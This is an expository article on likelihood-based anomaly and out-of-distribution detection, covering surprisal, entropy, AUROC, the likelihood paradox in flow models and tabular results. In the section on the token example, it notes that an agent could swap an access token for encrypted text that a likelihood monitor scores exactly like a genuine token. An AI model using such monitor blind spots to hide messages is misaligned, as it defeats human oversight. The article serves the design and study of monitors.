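# Telling expected randomness from real surprise in safety monitoring

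## What a likelihood-based monitor measures

A likelihood-based monitor is a program that checks a stream of data and raises an alarm when an item has low probability under a statistical model of normal behaviour. The items may be sensor readings, card payments, prompts sent to a language model, or commands run by an AI agent. The method is a form of anomaly detection. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Labelled anomalies are scarce and seldom cover the kinds that will appear later, so engineers usually train a model on normal data alone and treat data that deviates from it as suspect.

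Much of the data that passes through a computer is improbable by design. A new password, session key or file hash has almost certainly never occurred before, and any sensible model gives it a tiny probability even though nothing is wrong. Conversely, a secret key made up entirely of zeros points to a serious fault, but its probability may be no lower than that of any other key.

### The thresholding rule

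*Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) is the standard early statement of the method. Christopher Bishop wanted to know when to trust a neural network that monitored oil flow in pipelines, and reasoned that its outputs would be least reliable on inputs unlike its training data. The method fits a probability model to the normal inputs, computes the log-likelihood of each new input (the log of the probability the model gives it), and flags inputs whose log-likelihood falls below a cut-off. The model gives a probability for text, but for continuous data such as voltages it gives a density, meaning probability per unit of volume, which can exceed 1. For example, a value uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1 has density 10.

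Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, describe the common practice of setting the cut-off so that a fixed share of the normal data, say 95%, lies above it. This fixes the false positive rate, the share of normal items flagged, at 5%. On 10,000 normal items a day, that means 500 false alarms. If ten real anomalies also occur that day and the monitor catches them all, about one alarm in fifty is real.

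### Surprisal and entropy

Surprisal is the negative log-likelihood, measured here in bits. An outcome of probability *p* has surprisal log₂(1/*p*), so heads on a fair coin has a surprisal of 1 bit, and an event with one chance in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. A monitor that flags low-likelihood outcomes is therefore flagging high-surprisal ones.

Entropy is the surprisal that a model or source expects on average:

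H = Σ *p*(x) log₂(1/*p*(x)).

If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and tails has 3.32 bits. The entropy is their probability-weighted average, 0.47 bits. Subtracting the entropy from the observed surprisal gives the excess surprisal, which is 2.85 bits for tails and slightly negative for heads. Excess surprisal measures how much more surprising an outcome was than the model predicted, and a monitor can use it in place of raw surprisal.

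The surprisal of a sequence is the sum of the surprisals of its parts. A language model gives each piece of text, called a token, a probability that depends on the text before it, so every position has its own surprisal and entropy. (These tokens are unrelated to the access tokens discussed below.) Dividing the total surprisal in bits by the number of values in the input gives bits per dimension, the usual unit for comparing image models.

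Excess surprisal is harder to obtain than surprisal because it also requires the entropy, which depends on the whole distribution rather than one probability per position. *Certain but not Probable* (2025) notes that OpenAI and DeepSeek exposed only the 20 most probable options at each step, so entropies computed from them are probably slightly low. The error can be large on random content. If 1,000 options are equally likely, the true entropy is about 10 bits, but the top 20, rescaled to sum to one, give 4.3 bits. A monitor using those figures would report more than 5 bits of excess surprisal when the true value is zero.

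### Scoring the detector

An item is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source than the training data; otherwise it is in-distribution. If a monitor learned from one program's logs and 5 of today's 1,000 records come from a different program, those 5 are OOD whatever score they get. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a model of cats, where a dog comes from a distinct distribution but a LaPerm, a rare cat breed, is only an uncommon item from the same one. They use one word for both because the methods for detecting them are essentially the same. A low likelihood can therefore mean either a new source or a rare item from the old one. OOD items can also get high likelihoods. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that some image models rate abnormal pictures as more likely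 than normal ones.

Researchers usually summarise a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random anomalous item above a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. Suppose four normal items have surprisals of 28, 31, 36 and 128 bits, and two anomalous items have 90 and 320. The anomalous item scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. Even so, with a cut-off at 100 bits, the monitor flags one of the four normal items and misses one of the two anomalous ones.

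AUROC also depends on which data set is treated as normal. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) fitted a density model to features that an image classifier had extracted from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The model's likelihoods distinguished CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes, with an AUROC of 0.869. When they swapped the two data sets, the AUROC was 0.731.

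### The 32-digit token

For example, an agent might have to produce a random access token of 32 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f). The monitor's model correctly predicts the format and gives each of the 16 possible digits probability 1/16 at every position. Each digit therefore has a surprisal of 4 bits, and the whole token has 32 × 4 = 128 bits.

The model gives all 2¹²⁸ possible tokens the same probability, so a string of thirty-two zeros has the same surprisal as a properly random token, 128 bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same observation about coin flips: 1111111… has exactly the same self-information as 10011101…. The predicted entropy of the token is also 128 bits, so the excess surprisal is zero in both cases.

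Suppose the English sentence "Please send the files to my boss" appears in the same place instead. It has 32 characters, nine of which are valid hexadecimal digits. If the model gives each of the other 23 characters a probability of 2⁻²⁶, about one in 67 million, the sentence has a surprisal of 23 × 26 + 9 × 4 = 634 bits.

The last case is 32 random digits in the middle of ordinary prose, where the model predicted words. If the expected surprisal there is 1 bit per character and each digit has a surprisal of 10 bits, the digits total 320 bits against an expected 32. A monitor has to sort these cases as follows.

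| Case | Example | Surprisal (bits) | Predicted entropy (bits) | Right response | Cut-off at 100 bits | Cut-off at 150 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected randomness | Random digits in the token's place | 128 | 128 | Ignore | Flags it: wrong | Passes it: right |
| Unexpected randomness | Random digits in prose | 320 | 32 | Examine | Flags it: right | Flags it: right |
| Unexpected regularity, permitted symbols | Thirty-two zeros in the token's place | 128 | 128 | Examine | Flags it: right | Passes it: wrong |
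| Unexpected regularity, foreign symbols | English sentence in the token's place | 634 | 128 | Examine | Flags it: right | Flags it: right |

No cut-off gets every row right. A cut-off below 128 bits flags every legitimate token, and one above 128 bits misses the string of zeros. Switching to excess surprisal removes the false alarms on legitimate tokens, but the string of zeros still scores the same as a legitimate token, so an alarm for unusually low surprisal would not catch it either. Such an alarm could help where some symbols are likelier than others, and *Detecting Novel Processes with CANDIES* (2016) argues that a novelty detector has to watch high-density regions too, where normal observations are expected.

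The table holds the model's forecast fixed, which makes the monitor look better at catching random digits in prose than it is. A language model updates its forecast as it reads. Text that has begun as hexadecimal tends to continue that way, so the first three digits might have a surprisal of 10 bits each and the other 29 only 4 bits each. The total drops to 146 bits, and a monitor with a cut-off of 150 misses the digits. Lowering the cut-off to 140 works only if every legitimate token has 32 digits. A 40-digit commit hash, which identifies a saved version of some code, totals 160 bits and would trigger a false alarm. The first three digits still have 27 bits of excess surprisal, but a total over the whole passage doesn't reveal this.

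### Why the zeros slip through

Järve and colleagues set out the condition under which Bishop's rule is the best available. By a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the detector with the highest true positive rate at every false positive rate is the one that ranks items by the likelihood ratio

r(x) = *p*_out(x) / *p*_in(x),

the probability of the item under the anomalous source divided by its probability under the normal one. Usually nobody knows *p*_out. If it is uniform, however, r(x) is a constant divided by *p*_in(x), and ranking by low likelihood gives the same order as ranking by the ratio. So the thresholding rule carries a hidden assumption that anomalies could be anything at all, with equal probability.

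The normal source is itself uniform where the token appears, so both halves of the ratio are constant, r(x) is the same for every token, and the score carries no information. Le Lan and Dinh note that density scoring treats all points in any uniform distribution as equally regular. They add that infinitely many different regions contain 95% of a continuous distribution, so fixing the share of normal data does not determine which items to leave out. For the token, any 95% of the possible strings would do, and the density gives no reason to exclude the string of zeros.

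The zeros are suspicious because a specific fault would make them far more likely. Suppose a faulty generator returns thirty-two zeros one time in 1,024. The likelihood ratio for that string is 2⁻¹⁰ / 2⁻¹²⁸ = 2¹¹⁸. Even if only about one generator in a billion (2⁻³⁰) has the fault, the odds that this one is faulty are around 2⁸⁸ to 1 after it returns the zeros. The same fault would not make any particular ordinary-looking token more likely. Mathematicians can also formally define whether an individual string is random by how short a description it has, which avoids naming each fault in advance.

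Such faults occur in practice, and most are less obvious than a row of zeros. *Vibe Password Generation*, a test of leading language models by the security company Irregular, found that GPT, Claude and Gemini all wrote weak passwords, including a 16-character one from Claude that looked strong. According to Gizmodo, most of Gemini's passwords began with an upper- or lower-case K, and the generated passwords never repeated a character. A random 16-character password drawn from the 94 printable symbols has no repeated characters only about a quarter of the time, so the chance of getting ten such passwords in a row is roughly one in a million. A monitor whose model treated every character as equally likely would give these passwords the same score as good ones.

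### Noise, ignorance and the observer

A monitor could ignore uncertainty due to chance and attend to uncertainty due to ignorance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the two with a coin and a Swahili word. Whether a fair coin will land heads or tails is aleatoric uncertainty, which more data would not remove. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as uncertain whether "kichwa" means head or tail, 1 bit in both cases, but a dictionary would settle it. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right model.

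A single forecast does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin of unknown bias, with all biases equally plausible. For both coins, the forecast probability of heads is 1/2, so heads has a surprisal of 1 bit. The difference appears only as data accumulate. After ten heads in a row, the forecast for the fair coin is still 1/2, while the forecast for the unknown coin has risen to 11/12, and another head has a surprisal of only 0.13 bits. Methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty mostly try to measure how much a forecast could change with more data.

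Whether uncertainty is reducible also depends on what the observer can see. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes overlap when the learner sees one feature but separate cleanly when it also sees a second, so what had counted as noise disappears. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) calls aleatoric uncertainty irreducible only "within the chosen modelling framework". *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and recommends abandoning both terms because they cause confusion. That seems unnecessary for a monitor, provided its designers state what it can observe.

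Whether more data reduces uncertainty depends on the kind of data as well as the amount. Young (2026) constructs a case in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with a hidden bit that is 0 or 1 with equal chance. All the training data come from one setting, where labels are coin flips unrelated to the bit. The forecast is for another setting, where the label equals the bit. The forecast's uncertainty is 1 bit, and the standard measure classes all of it as epistemic because knowing the hidden bit would remove it. A million more records from the training setting would not reduce this uncertainty, but one record from the other setting would eliminate it. A token generator's monitor can be in the same position. Suppose the generator's code returns a fixed string whenever the hardware source of randomness fails, and the source has never failed. No number of past tokens would reveal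 the defect, but inspecting the code would.

Computing power also limits what a monitor can predict. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that stretches a short seed into a long output. It might turn a 128-bit seed into a million hexadecimal digits, which contain at most 128 bits of entropy for an observer with unlimited computation. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer that lacks the seed and can run only computations of feasible length, the entropy is close to the maximum of about four million bits. Their proof applies to generators that meet the cryptographic definition of security, which are conjectured to exist. A monitor without the seed should treat such digits as random, because it has no feasible way to predict them.

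Encrypted text looks equally random to anyone without the key. If an agent replaced the token with 128 bits of an encrypted message, the surprisal would be 128 bits and the excess would be zero, the same as for a genuine token.

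## Why generative models can rate unfamiliar data as more likely than their own

Flagging low-likelihood items works only if a model assigns a higher likelihood to its own kind of data than to most other data. In the access-token example, the string of zeros had the same likelihood as legitimate tokens. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that several kinds of image model even assign a higher likelihood to pictures from an unfamiliar data set than to the pictures they learned from.

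### Photographs and house numbers

Most of the experiments used Glow, a type of normalizing flow. This is a neural network that converts an image into an equally long list of numbers and can convert the list back exactly. Training adjusts the network until the numbers look like independent draws from a bell curve. The density of an image is the density of its list, corrected for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around that image.

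Nalisnick and colleagues trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs, and tested it on new CIFAR-10 images and on SVHN, a set of pictures of house numbers. They trained another on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, and tested it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They also tested both models on images of a single flat shade and images of random pixels. The table gives the averages in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely.

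| Test images | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| New images from the model's own data set | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Unfamiliar data set (SVHN or MNIST) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| One flat shade | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random pixels | 15.773 | 8.686 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colours each), so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension between photographs and house numbers comes to about 3,300 bits per image. For clothes and digits, which have 784 values per image, the gap is about 880 bits. Histograms showed that the whole distribution had shifted, so a few extreme images did not cause these gaps. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, later measured an AUROC of 0.055 for Glow on photographs against house numbers. This means that when a photograph was paired with a house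 number, the photograph had the higher likelihood only about one time in eighteen.

The flat grey image is about 8,800 bits more likely under the model than the average photograph. A monitor built on this model would flag the static from a broken camera but pass a blank grey frame, because the model can rate unexpectedly regular images as more likely than normal ones.

The reversal also appeared with other data sets. A Glow model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, gave house numbers a higher likelihood than faces. Another, trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, gave house numbers a much higher likelihood than ImageNet images, and the two CIFAR sets a modestly higher one. RealNVP, an earlier flow, showed the same reversal, as did two models that are not flows: PixelCNN, which predicts the values in an image one after another, and a variational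 autoencoder, which compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs it. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. Stopping training early would not have helped, since house numbers scored higher throughout training.

The effect is not symmetric. A Glow model trained on house numbers correctly gives photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers, and Kirichenko and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.991 for this case.

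### Variance and curvature

The log-likelihood that a flow gives to an image *x* has two parts:

log *p*(x) = log *p*_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The first term is the log-density of the converted list f(x). The second, the volume term, measures how much the network stretches space around *x*. When Nalisnick and colleagues plotted the two separately, house numbers scored slightly below photographs on the first term and well above them on the volume term. Because the volume term seemed to be the cause, they trained a version of Glow in which it is the same for every image, but house numbers still came out more likely than photographs.

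This constant-volume model is simple enough to analyse. Let *p*\* be the source of the training data and *q* the outside source. Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the log-likelihood around the average image *x*₀ by a quadratic. If both sources have the same average image, the linear terms cancel, leaving

E_q[log *p*(x)] − E_p\*[log *p*(x)] ≈ ½ Tr{∇² log *p*(x₀) (Σ_q − Σ_p\*)}.

E_q means the average over data from *q*. The matrices Σ_q and Σ_p\* describe how widely each source spreads around the average image, and ∇² log *p* is the curvature of the log-likelihood. Near a peak the curvature is negative, so data clustered close to the peak have a higher average log-likelihood than data spread far from it. Suppose the model is a bell curve with variance 1, which fits its training data perfectly. Outside data with the same mean and a variance of 0.25 have an average surprisal 0.54 bits lower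 than the training data.

In the constant-volume Glow, the curvature for colour channel *c* is −α_c²/σ², where α_c depends on the network's weights and σ² is the variance of the bell curve. The total variances in the three channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for house numbers, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for photographs. Substituting them gives a predicted advantage for house numbers of

(1/2σ²)(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²).

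This cannot be negative, whatever the weights, which fits the finding that averaging five models did not help. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. The analysis also implies that reducing an image's contrast should make it more likely. They confirmed this by moving pixel values towards mid-grey, which raised the likelihood of both photographs and house numbers.

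Nalisnick and colleagues call the approximation crude. It is accurate only near the average image, and the average images of the two sets differ by up to 38 brightness levels out of 256 at some pixels. The derivation also ignores correlations between pixels. Variance can be only part of the explanation, because shuffling the pixels of every photograph would leave their overall variance unchanged but turn the pictures into noise, which the model rates as extremely unlikely.

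### The entropy identity

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, offer an explanation that needs no quadratic approximation and applies to any model with a likelihood. It starts from the average surprisal of data from a source *q* under a model *p*. Multiplying and dividing by *q*(x) inside the logarithm splits it into two sums:

Σ *q*(x) log₂(1/*p*(x)) = Σ *q*(x) log₂(*q*(x)/*p*(x)) + Σ *q*(x) log₂(1/*q*(x)).

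The first sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(*q*, *p*). It is the extra surprisal that results from using *p* to predict data that really come from *q*. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The second sum is the entropy of the source, H(*q*). Reversing the signs gives the average log-likelihood:

E_q[log₂ *p*(x)] = −KL(*q*, *p*) − H(*q*).

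For densities, integrals replace the sums. The KL term measures how badly the model fits the source, which is the quantity a monitor needs. The entropy term depends only on how unpredictable the source is, so it is the same under any model.

The outside source gets the higher average likelihood when

KL(*q*, *p*) + H(*q*) < KL(*p*\*, *p*) + H(*p*\*).

If the model fits its training source perfectly, KL(*p*\*, *p*) is zero and the condition becomes H(*p*\*) − H(*q*) > KL(*q*, *p*\*). The model then rates outside data as more likely on average if the outside source's entropy is lower by more than KL(*q*, *p*\*), the penalty for being unfamiliar. Since KL is never negative, the outside source must have the lower entropy, so for perfect models the reversal can happen in at most one direction, which explains the asymmetry.

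Suppose a monitor has a perfect model of the coin that lands heads nine times in ten, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits per toss. Someone replaces the coin with one that lands heads 99 times in 100, which has an entropy of 0.08 bits per toss. The KL divergence is 0.10 bits, so the new coin's average surprisal under the model is 0.18 bits per toss. Over 100 tosses, the new coin averages about 18 bits and the original about 47, so the monitor would rate the new coin as more normal than the original.

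Outside items can have a higher average log-likelihood without scoring higher in most individual comparisons. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem therefore use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall far from its mean, to bound how often outside items score higher. Let μ be the outside item's average advantage in log-likelihood, and σ² the sum of the variances of the two log-likelihoods. If μ is positive, the outside item scores higher in at least 1 − σ²/μ² of pairs. For 100 tosses of the two coins, μ is 28.5 bits and σ² is about 100, so the substitute scores higher at least 88% of the time, and the exact figure is over 99%.

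The identity also applies to the Glow results. A model's average surprisal on its own source is that source's entropy plus a non-negative KL term, so it can serve as a rough estimate of the entropy. New house numbers averaged 2.057 bits per dimension under the Glow model trained on house numbers and 2.389 under the one trained on photographs. The difference of 0.332, or about 1,020 bits per image, is an estimate of the penalty for being unfamiliar. Photographs averaged 3.464 under their own model, so their entropy exceeds that of house numbers by roughly 1.407 bits per dimension, or 4,320 bits per image. Subtracting the penalty leaves 3,300 bits, which is the observed advantage of house numbers over photographs under the photograph model. The entropy gap and the penalty are only estimates, since neither model is perfect. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem left measuring the two terms to future work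 because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

They also point out that if a perfect model of photographs gave house numbers zero probability, the KL term would be infinite and the model could not rate house numbers as more likely than photographs. Poor fit may therefore be part of the problem, though researchers disagree about how large a part it plays.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested the entropy explanation by raising the entropy of the outside data. They added increasing amounts of random noise to images of house numbers and scored them with Glow models trained on photographs or faces. The AUROC started very low and rose to nearly 1 once the standard deviation of the noise passed about 0.01. This fits the explanation but does not isolate entropy, because noise can also change the KL term. Damage to the images is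 an unlikely cause, because in earlier work that Kim and Yoon cite, reducing images to a constant shade also destroyed their content but made the reversal worse.

In another experiment, they used a separate pretrained network to measure how similar each test image was to the training images, and added more noise to the less similar ones. The flow then rated familiar images as more likely than unfamiliar ones, as expected. This worked about as well when the flow received only the noise, without the image. The pretrained network alone was therefore recognizing which images were unfamiliar, and the flow's likelihood only reflected the amount of noise.

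### Neighbouring pixels

The estimated penalty is 1,020 bits, only about a seventh of the surprisal that the photograph model gives to a house number, even though the two sets of images show completely different things. Kirichenko and colleagues traced this small penalty to how flows predict pixels.

Glow and RealNVP consist of coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into two parts, leaves one unchanged, and uses a neural network to predict the other from it. The layer subtracts the prediction and multiplies the remainder by a scale factor, which the same network outputs. A large factor raises the volume term, but if the remainder is also large, the scaled values fall far from the center of the bell curve and the density drops. Large factors therefore raise the likelihood only where the predictions are accurate. An image gets a high likelihood when one part of it is easy to predict from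 the other.

Images are commonly divided in a chequerboard pattern, so every hidden pixel has visible neighbours. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in pictures of both clothes and digits. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a RealNVP model trained only on clothes predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well. Simple pictures contain many patches of uniform colour, such as backgrounds, where a hidden pixel is almost certainly the same colour as its neighbours. The scale factors were largest in these patches.

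Hiding the whole top or bottom half of an image removes most of the nearby clues, yet later layers still reconstructed the hidden half almost perfectly, even for digits. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, but it encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it. This works on any image with structure, so it also raises the likelihood of unfamiliar images.

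Kirichenko and colleagues restricted both mechanisms by forcing the prediction network to pass its information through a narrow layer of 10 or 50 values. The model trained on clothes then gave clothes a much higher likelihood than digits. For the model trained on faces, the same change narrowed the gap, but house numbers still scored slightly higher than faces.

A flow has enough capacity to tell the data sets apart. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a model to raise the likelihood of photographs and lower that of house numbers, it separated the two clearly. However, it still gave celebrity faces likelihoods similar to those of photographs, so training against one kind of outside data did not ensure that it could detect another. They also prove that the likelihood of the training data does not determine the likelihood of outside images. For any bounded density and any finite set of outside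 images, some other density gives the same values to the training images and arbitrarily high values to the outside images. What the model does with unfamiliar data therefore depends on its architecture and training procedure.

The flows did learn something about content. Kirichenko and colleagues took a flow trained on faces, used it to convert pictures of house numbers into lists of numbers, and replaced the numbers for a square in the middle with new random draws. When they converted the lists back, faces appeared in the squares. The model could evidently produce faces, but the lack of a face lowered a house-number picture's likelihood by less than its easily predicted pixels raised it.

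Changing the input had a larger effect than changing the flow. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the pixels with 1,792 features extracted by an image classifier trained to recognise objects. With a RealNVP flow, the AUROC rose from 0.06 to 0.73 for photographs against house numbers, and from 0.063 to above 0.99 for faces against house numbers. Each image has more than half as many features as pixel values, so the lower dimension alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

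### Newer flow models

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use rectified flow, a newer design in which a network learns to move random noise towards images along straight lines. To calculate an image's likelihood, one runs the process backwards to noise and adds up how much the flow expands or contracts space on the way.

Rao and Moyer (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, found that rectified flow models also favour simple images. They trained one on half of the CIFAR-10 training images and computed likelihoods for images it had not seen. The most likely images were plain and compressed to small files, while the least likely were full of detail. The evidence consists of example images, all from CIFAR-10, rather than an AUROC, so it does not measure how often the model would rate a house number as more likely than a photograph.

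Speech-synthesis models, like image models, can give high likelihoods to out-of-distribution samples. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and Svendsen, 2026) found this in models that, like rectified flows, transform noise continuously. Measurements of how the flow moved each sample detected mispronounced sounds better than the sample's likelihood did.

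Other scores can make the opposite error and rate simple content as too unusual. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes a detector that runs images backwards through a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tests whether the result looks like ordinary random noise. It separated photographs from house numbers well overall, but flat backgrounds did not turn into ordinary noise, so some CIFAR-10 photographs also looked anomalous.

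Likelihood still works in some settings. *FlowGuard* (2026) describes a flow-based monitor for an intrusion detection system that protects energy networks. Attackers try to copy the system by sending it large numbers of artificial queries. These queries had lower likelihoods than legitimate ones, so the monitor could flag queries whose likelihood fell below a cut-off. The paper still advises checking, for each combination of data and model, whether unfamiliar data gets lower or higher likelihoods.

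### Why tables of data rarely show the effect

Network records are more like spreadsheets than pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues had tried flows on two tabular data sets from particle physics and obtained AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.88, with considerable overlap between normal and outside data. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) extended the test to all 47 tabular data sets in ADBench, a standard collection for anomaly detection. They trained each detector on half of the normal records and tested it on the rest together with the anomalies. Ranking records by their likelihood under a simple flow gave a mean AUROC of 0.8575, the best of the 14 methods, followed by 0.8363 for the runner-up. They chose one configuration for each method by its mean AUROC on the same data sets, so all the scores are probably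 somewhat optimistic.

A low AUROC can mean that the model prefers anomalies, or simply that the anomalies are hard to recognise. Kim and colleagues therefore define the effect by comparison with other detectors. It occurs on a data set if two conditions hold:

1. The share of other methods with a higher AUROC than the likelihood test is greater than a threshold β.
2. Even the smallest lead among those better methods is greater than a threshold γ.

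The comparison of photographs with house numbers easily meets the definition, since likelihood has an AUROC of about 0.06 while other methods exceed 0.90. Kim and colleagues tried β from 8/13 to 12/13 and γ from 0.3 to 0.6, and no tabular data set met the definition.

The second condition makes this test very strict. If twelve methods beat the likelihood test by a wide margin and a thirteenth beats it only slightly, the definition does not count the data set. But the largest lead that any method had on any data set was 0.166, so using the average or largest lead instead of the smallest would not have changed the result.

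The likelihood test produced a reversal (an AUROC below 0.5) on one of 47 data sets, yeast, where it scored 0.465. Eight of the other 13 methods also scored below 0.5 there, and the best reached only 0.63, so the anomalies in yeast are evidently hard for most detectors to recognise.

Kim and colleagues give two reasons for the contrast with images. The first is that most of the tables have fewer than 100 features, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. They prove that if features are independent and the entropy condition for a reversal holds, a lower bound on the gap between normal and anomalous data becomes more negative in proportion to the number of features. In the two-coin example, the AUROC is 0.46 with one toss per item, which is barely worse than guessing, but it falls to 0.21 with ten tosses and about 0.001 with a hundred. It falls because the average difference between the two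 coins' scores grows faster with the number of tosses than chance variation does.

To test this on real data, they reduced images to smaller numbers of roughly independent components and trained flows on the results.

| Normal data / outside data | AUROC with 1,024 components | AUROC with 30 components |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.231 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.084 | 0.349 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.121 | 0.471 |
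| SVHN / CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.862 |

With fewer components, the reversal weakened but never disappeared, and detection in the other direction became slightly worse. Dimension therefore seems to amplify the difference between sources without determining which one is rated more likely. InternetAds, the ADBench table with the most features (1,555), supports this reading, since the likelihood test still scored 0.87 on it.

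The second reason is correlation between features. A table might contain an age, a blood pressure and a postcode, which are less closely related than neighbouring pixels. Kim and colleagues estimated each data set's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the data vary, and divided it by the number of features. The ratio was at most 0.02 for four image data sets and ranged from 0.39 to 0.81 for four tables they list as examples. Of the 28 tables on which the likelihood test did not rank first or second, 82% had a ratio below 0.5, but that figure is hard to interpret without the corresponding share for the other 19 tables.

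Neither reason establishes which source has the higher entropy, although the identity shows that this is decisive. If anomalies in tables are usually more scattered than normal records, likelihood would rank them correctly regardless of the number of features or how correlated they are. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the entropies are unknown for real tables. They also leave out raw genomic data, which can have tens of thousands of closely correlated features, so their result does not cover the tables that most resemble images.

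## Is the model wrong, or is density the wrong measure?

The entropy identity gives the condition under which a model assigns a higher density to outside data than to its own, but it does not show what to fix. If the models are inaccurate, better ones should give house numbers a very low density, and the thresholding rule can stay. If a perfect model would show the same reversal, the monitor needs a different score. Researchers have proposed three explanations: the models misestimate the density, density depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, or a region can have a high density and still contain almost no probability.

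### Estimation error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that the models are wrong. Their argument rests on the support of a distribution, meaning the set of outcomes it can produce. CIFAR-10 contains images of animals and vehicles, and they would not expect its source to produce a house number even in an infinite number of draws. If they are right, the true density of the CIFAR-10 source is zero at every house number, and a perfect model would separate the two sets of images with an AUROC of 1. Real models give house numbers a high density, so by this argument their density estimates for those images must be wrong.

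One might expect a model that is so wrong to generate house numbers, which models trained on photographs do not do. Zhang and colleagues answer with a counting example. Suppose the normal source produces 10⁶ different items with equal probability, and the outside source produces 10⁴ other items. A perfect model gives each normal item a probability of 10⁻⁶ and each outside item zero. A slightly wrong model moves 1% of the probability to the outside items:

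- each normal item now has probability 0.99/10⁶ = 0.99 × 10⁻⁶;
- each outside item now has probability 0.01/10⁴ = 10⁻⁶.

Every outside item is now more likely than every normal one, so the AUROC drops from 1 to 0. Yet 99% of the items the model generates are still normal, and the average log-likelihood of normal data (in natural logarithms) falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8255, a loss of 0.0145 bits per item. With 100 outside items instead of 10⁴, misplacing 0.01% of the probability is enough to cause the same drop in AUROC, and the average log-likelihood falls only to −13.8156.

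The same arithmetic works at the scale of real images. By the rough estimates given earlier, photographs have about 4,320 bits more entropy than house numbers, so there are effectively 2⁴³²⁰ times as many of them. Under Glow, a single house number is about 2³³⁰⁰ times as likely as a single photograph. All house numbers together have a probability of around 2⁻¹⁰²⁰, so nobody would ever see the model generate one. Zhang and colleagues also point out that far more combinations of pixels make a textured pattern than a smooth one, which is a reason to expect such a difference in numbers.

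Ordinary training does little to correct the error. Maximum-likelihood training penalises a model without limit for giving a real image zero probability, but barely penalises it for spreading a little probability over images that never occur. Different training can correct the error without changing the architecture. Kirichenko and colleagues had shown this for a flow, and Zhang and colleagues did the same with PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, by training it to raise the likelihood of clothes while lowering that of handwritten digits. The AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of new pictures of clothes fell by less than 1%, from −1,550 to −1,562. Because the training used the digits themselves, the result does not show that a model could learn the same solution from clothes alone.

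Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test whether the supports are separate. This matters because if the supports overlap, an inaccurate model can detect outside data better than a perfect one. To show this, they treated a trained Glow model as the true source, so that they knew its density exactly, and briefly trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 images generated by the first. The smaller model fitted the source worse (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45) but separated the source's images from celebrity faces better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96 for the true density.

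*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which a wrong model detects outside values better than the true density does. Normal values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and outside values follow one centred on 2, both with variance 1. The true density ranks values by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model wrongly centred far to the left ranks them from lowest to highest, which gives 0.921. The wrong model does better because outside values tend to be high, whereas the true density also flags unusually low values.

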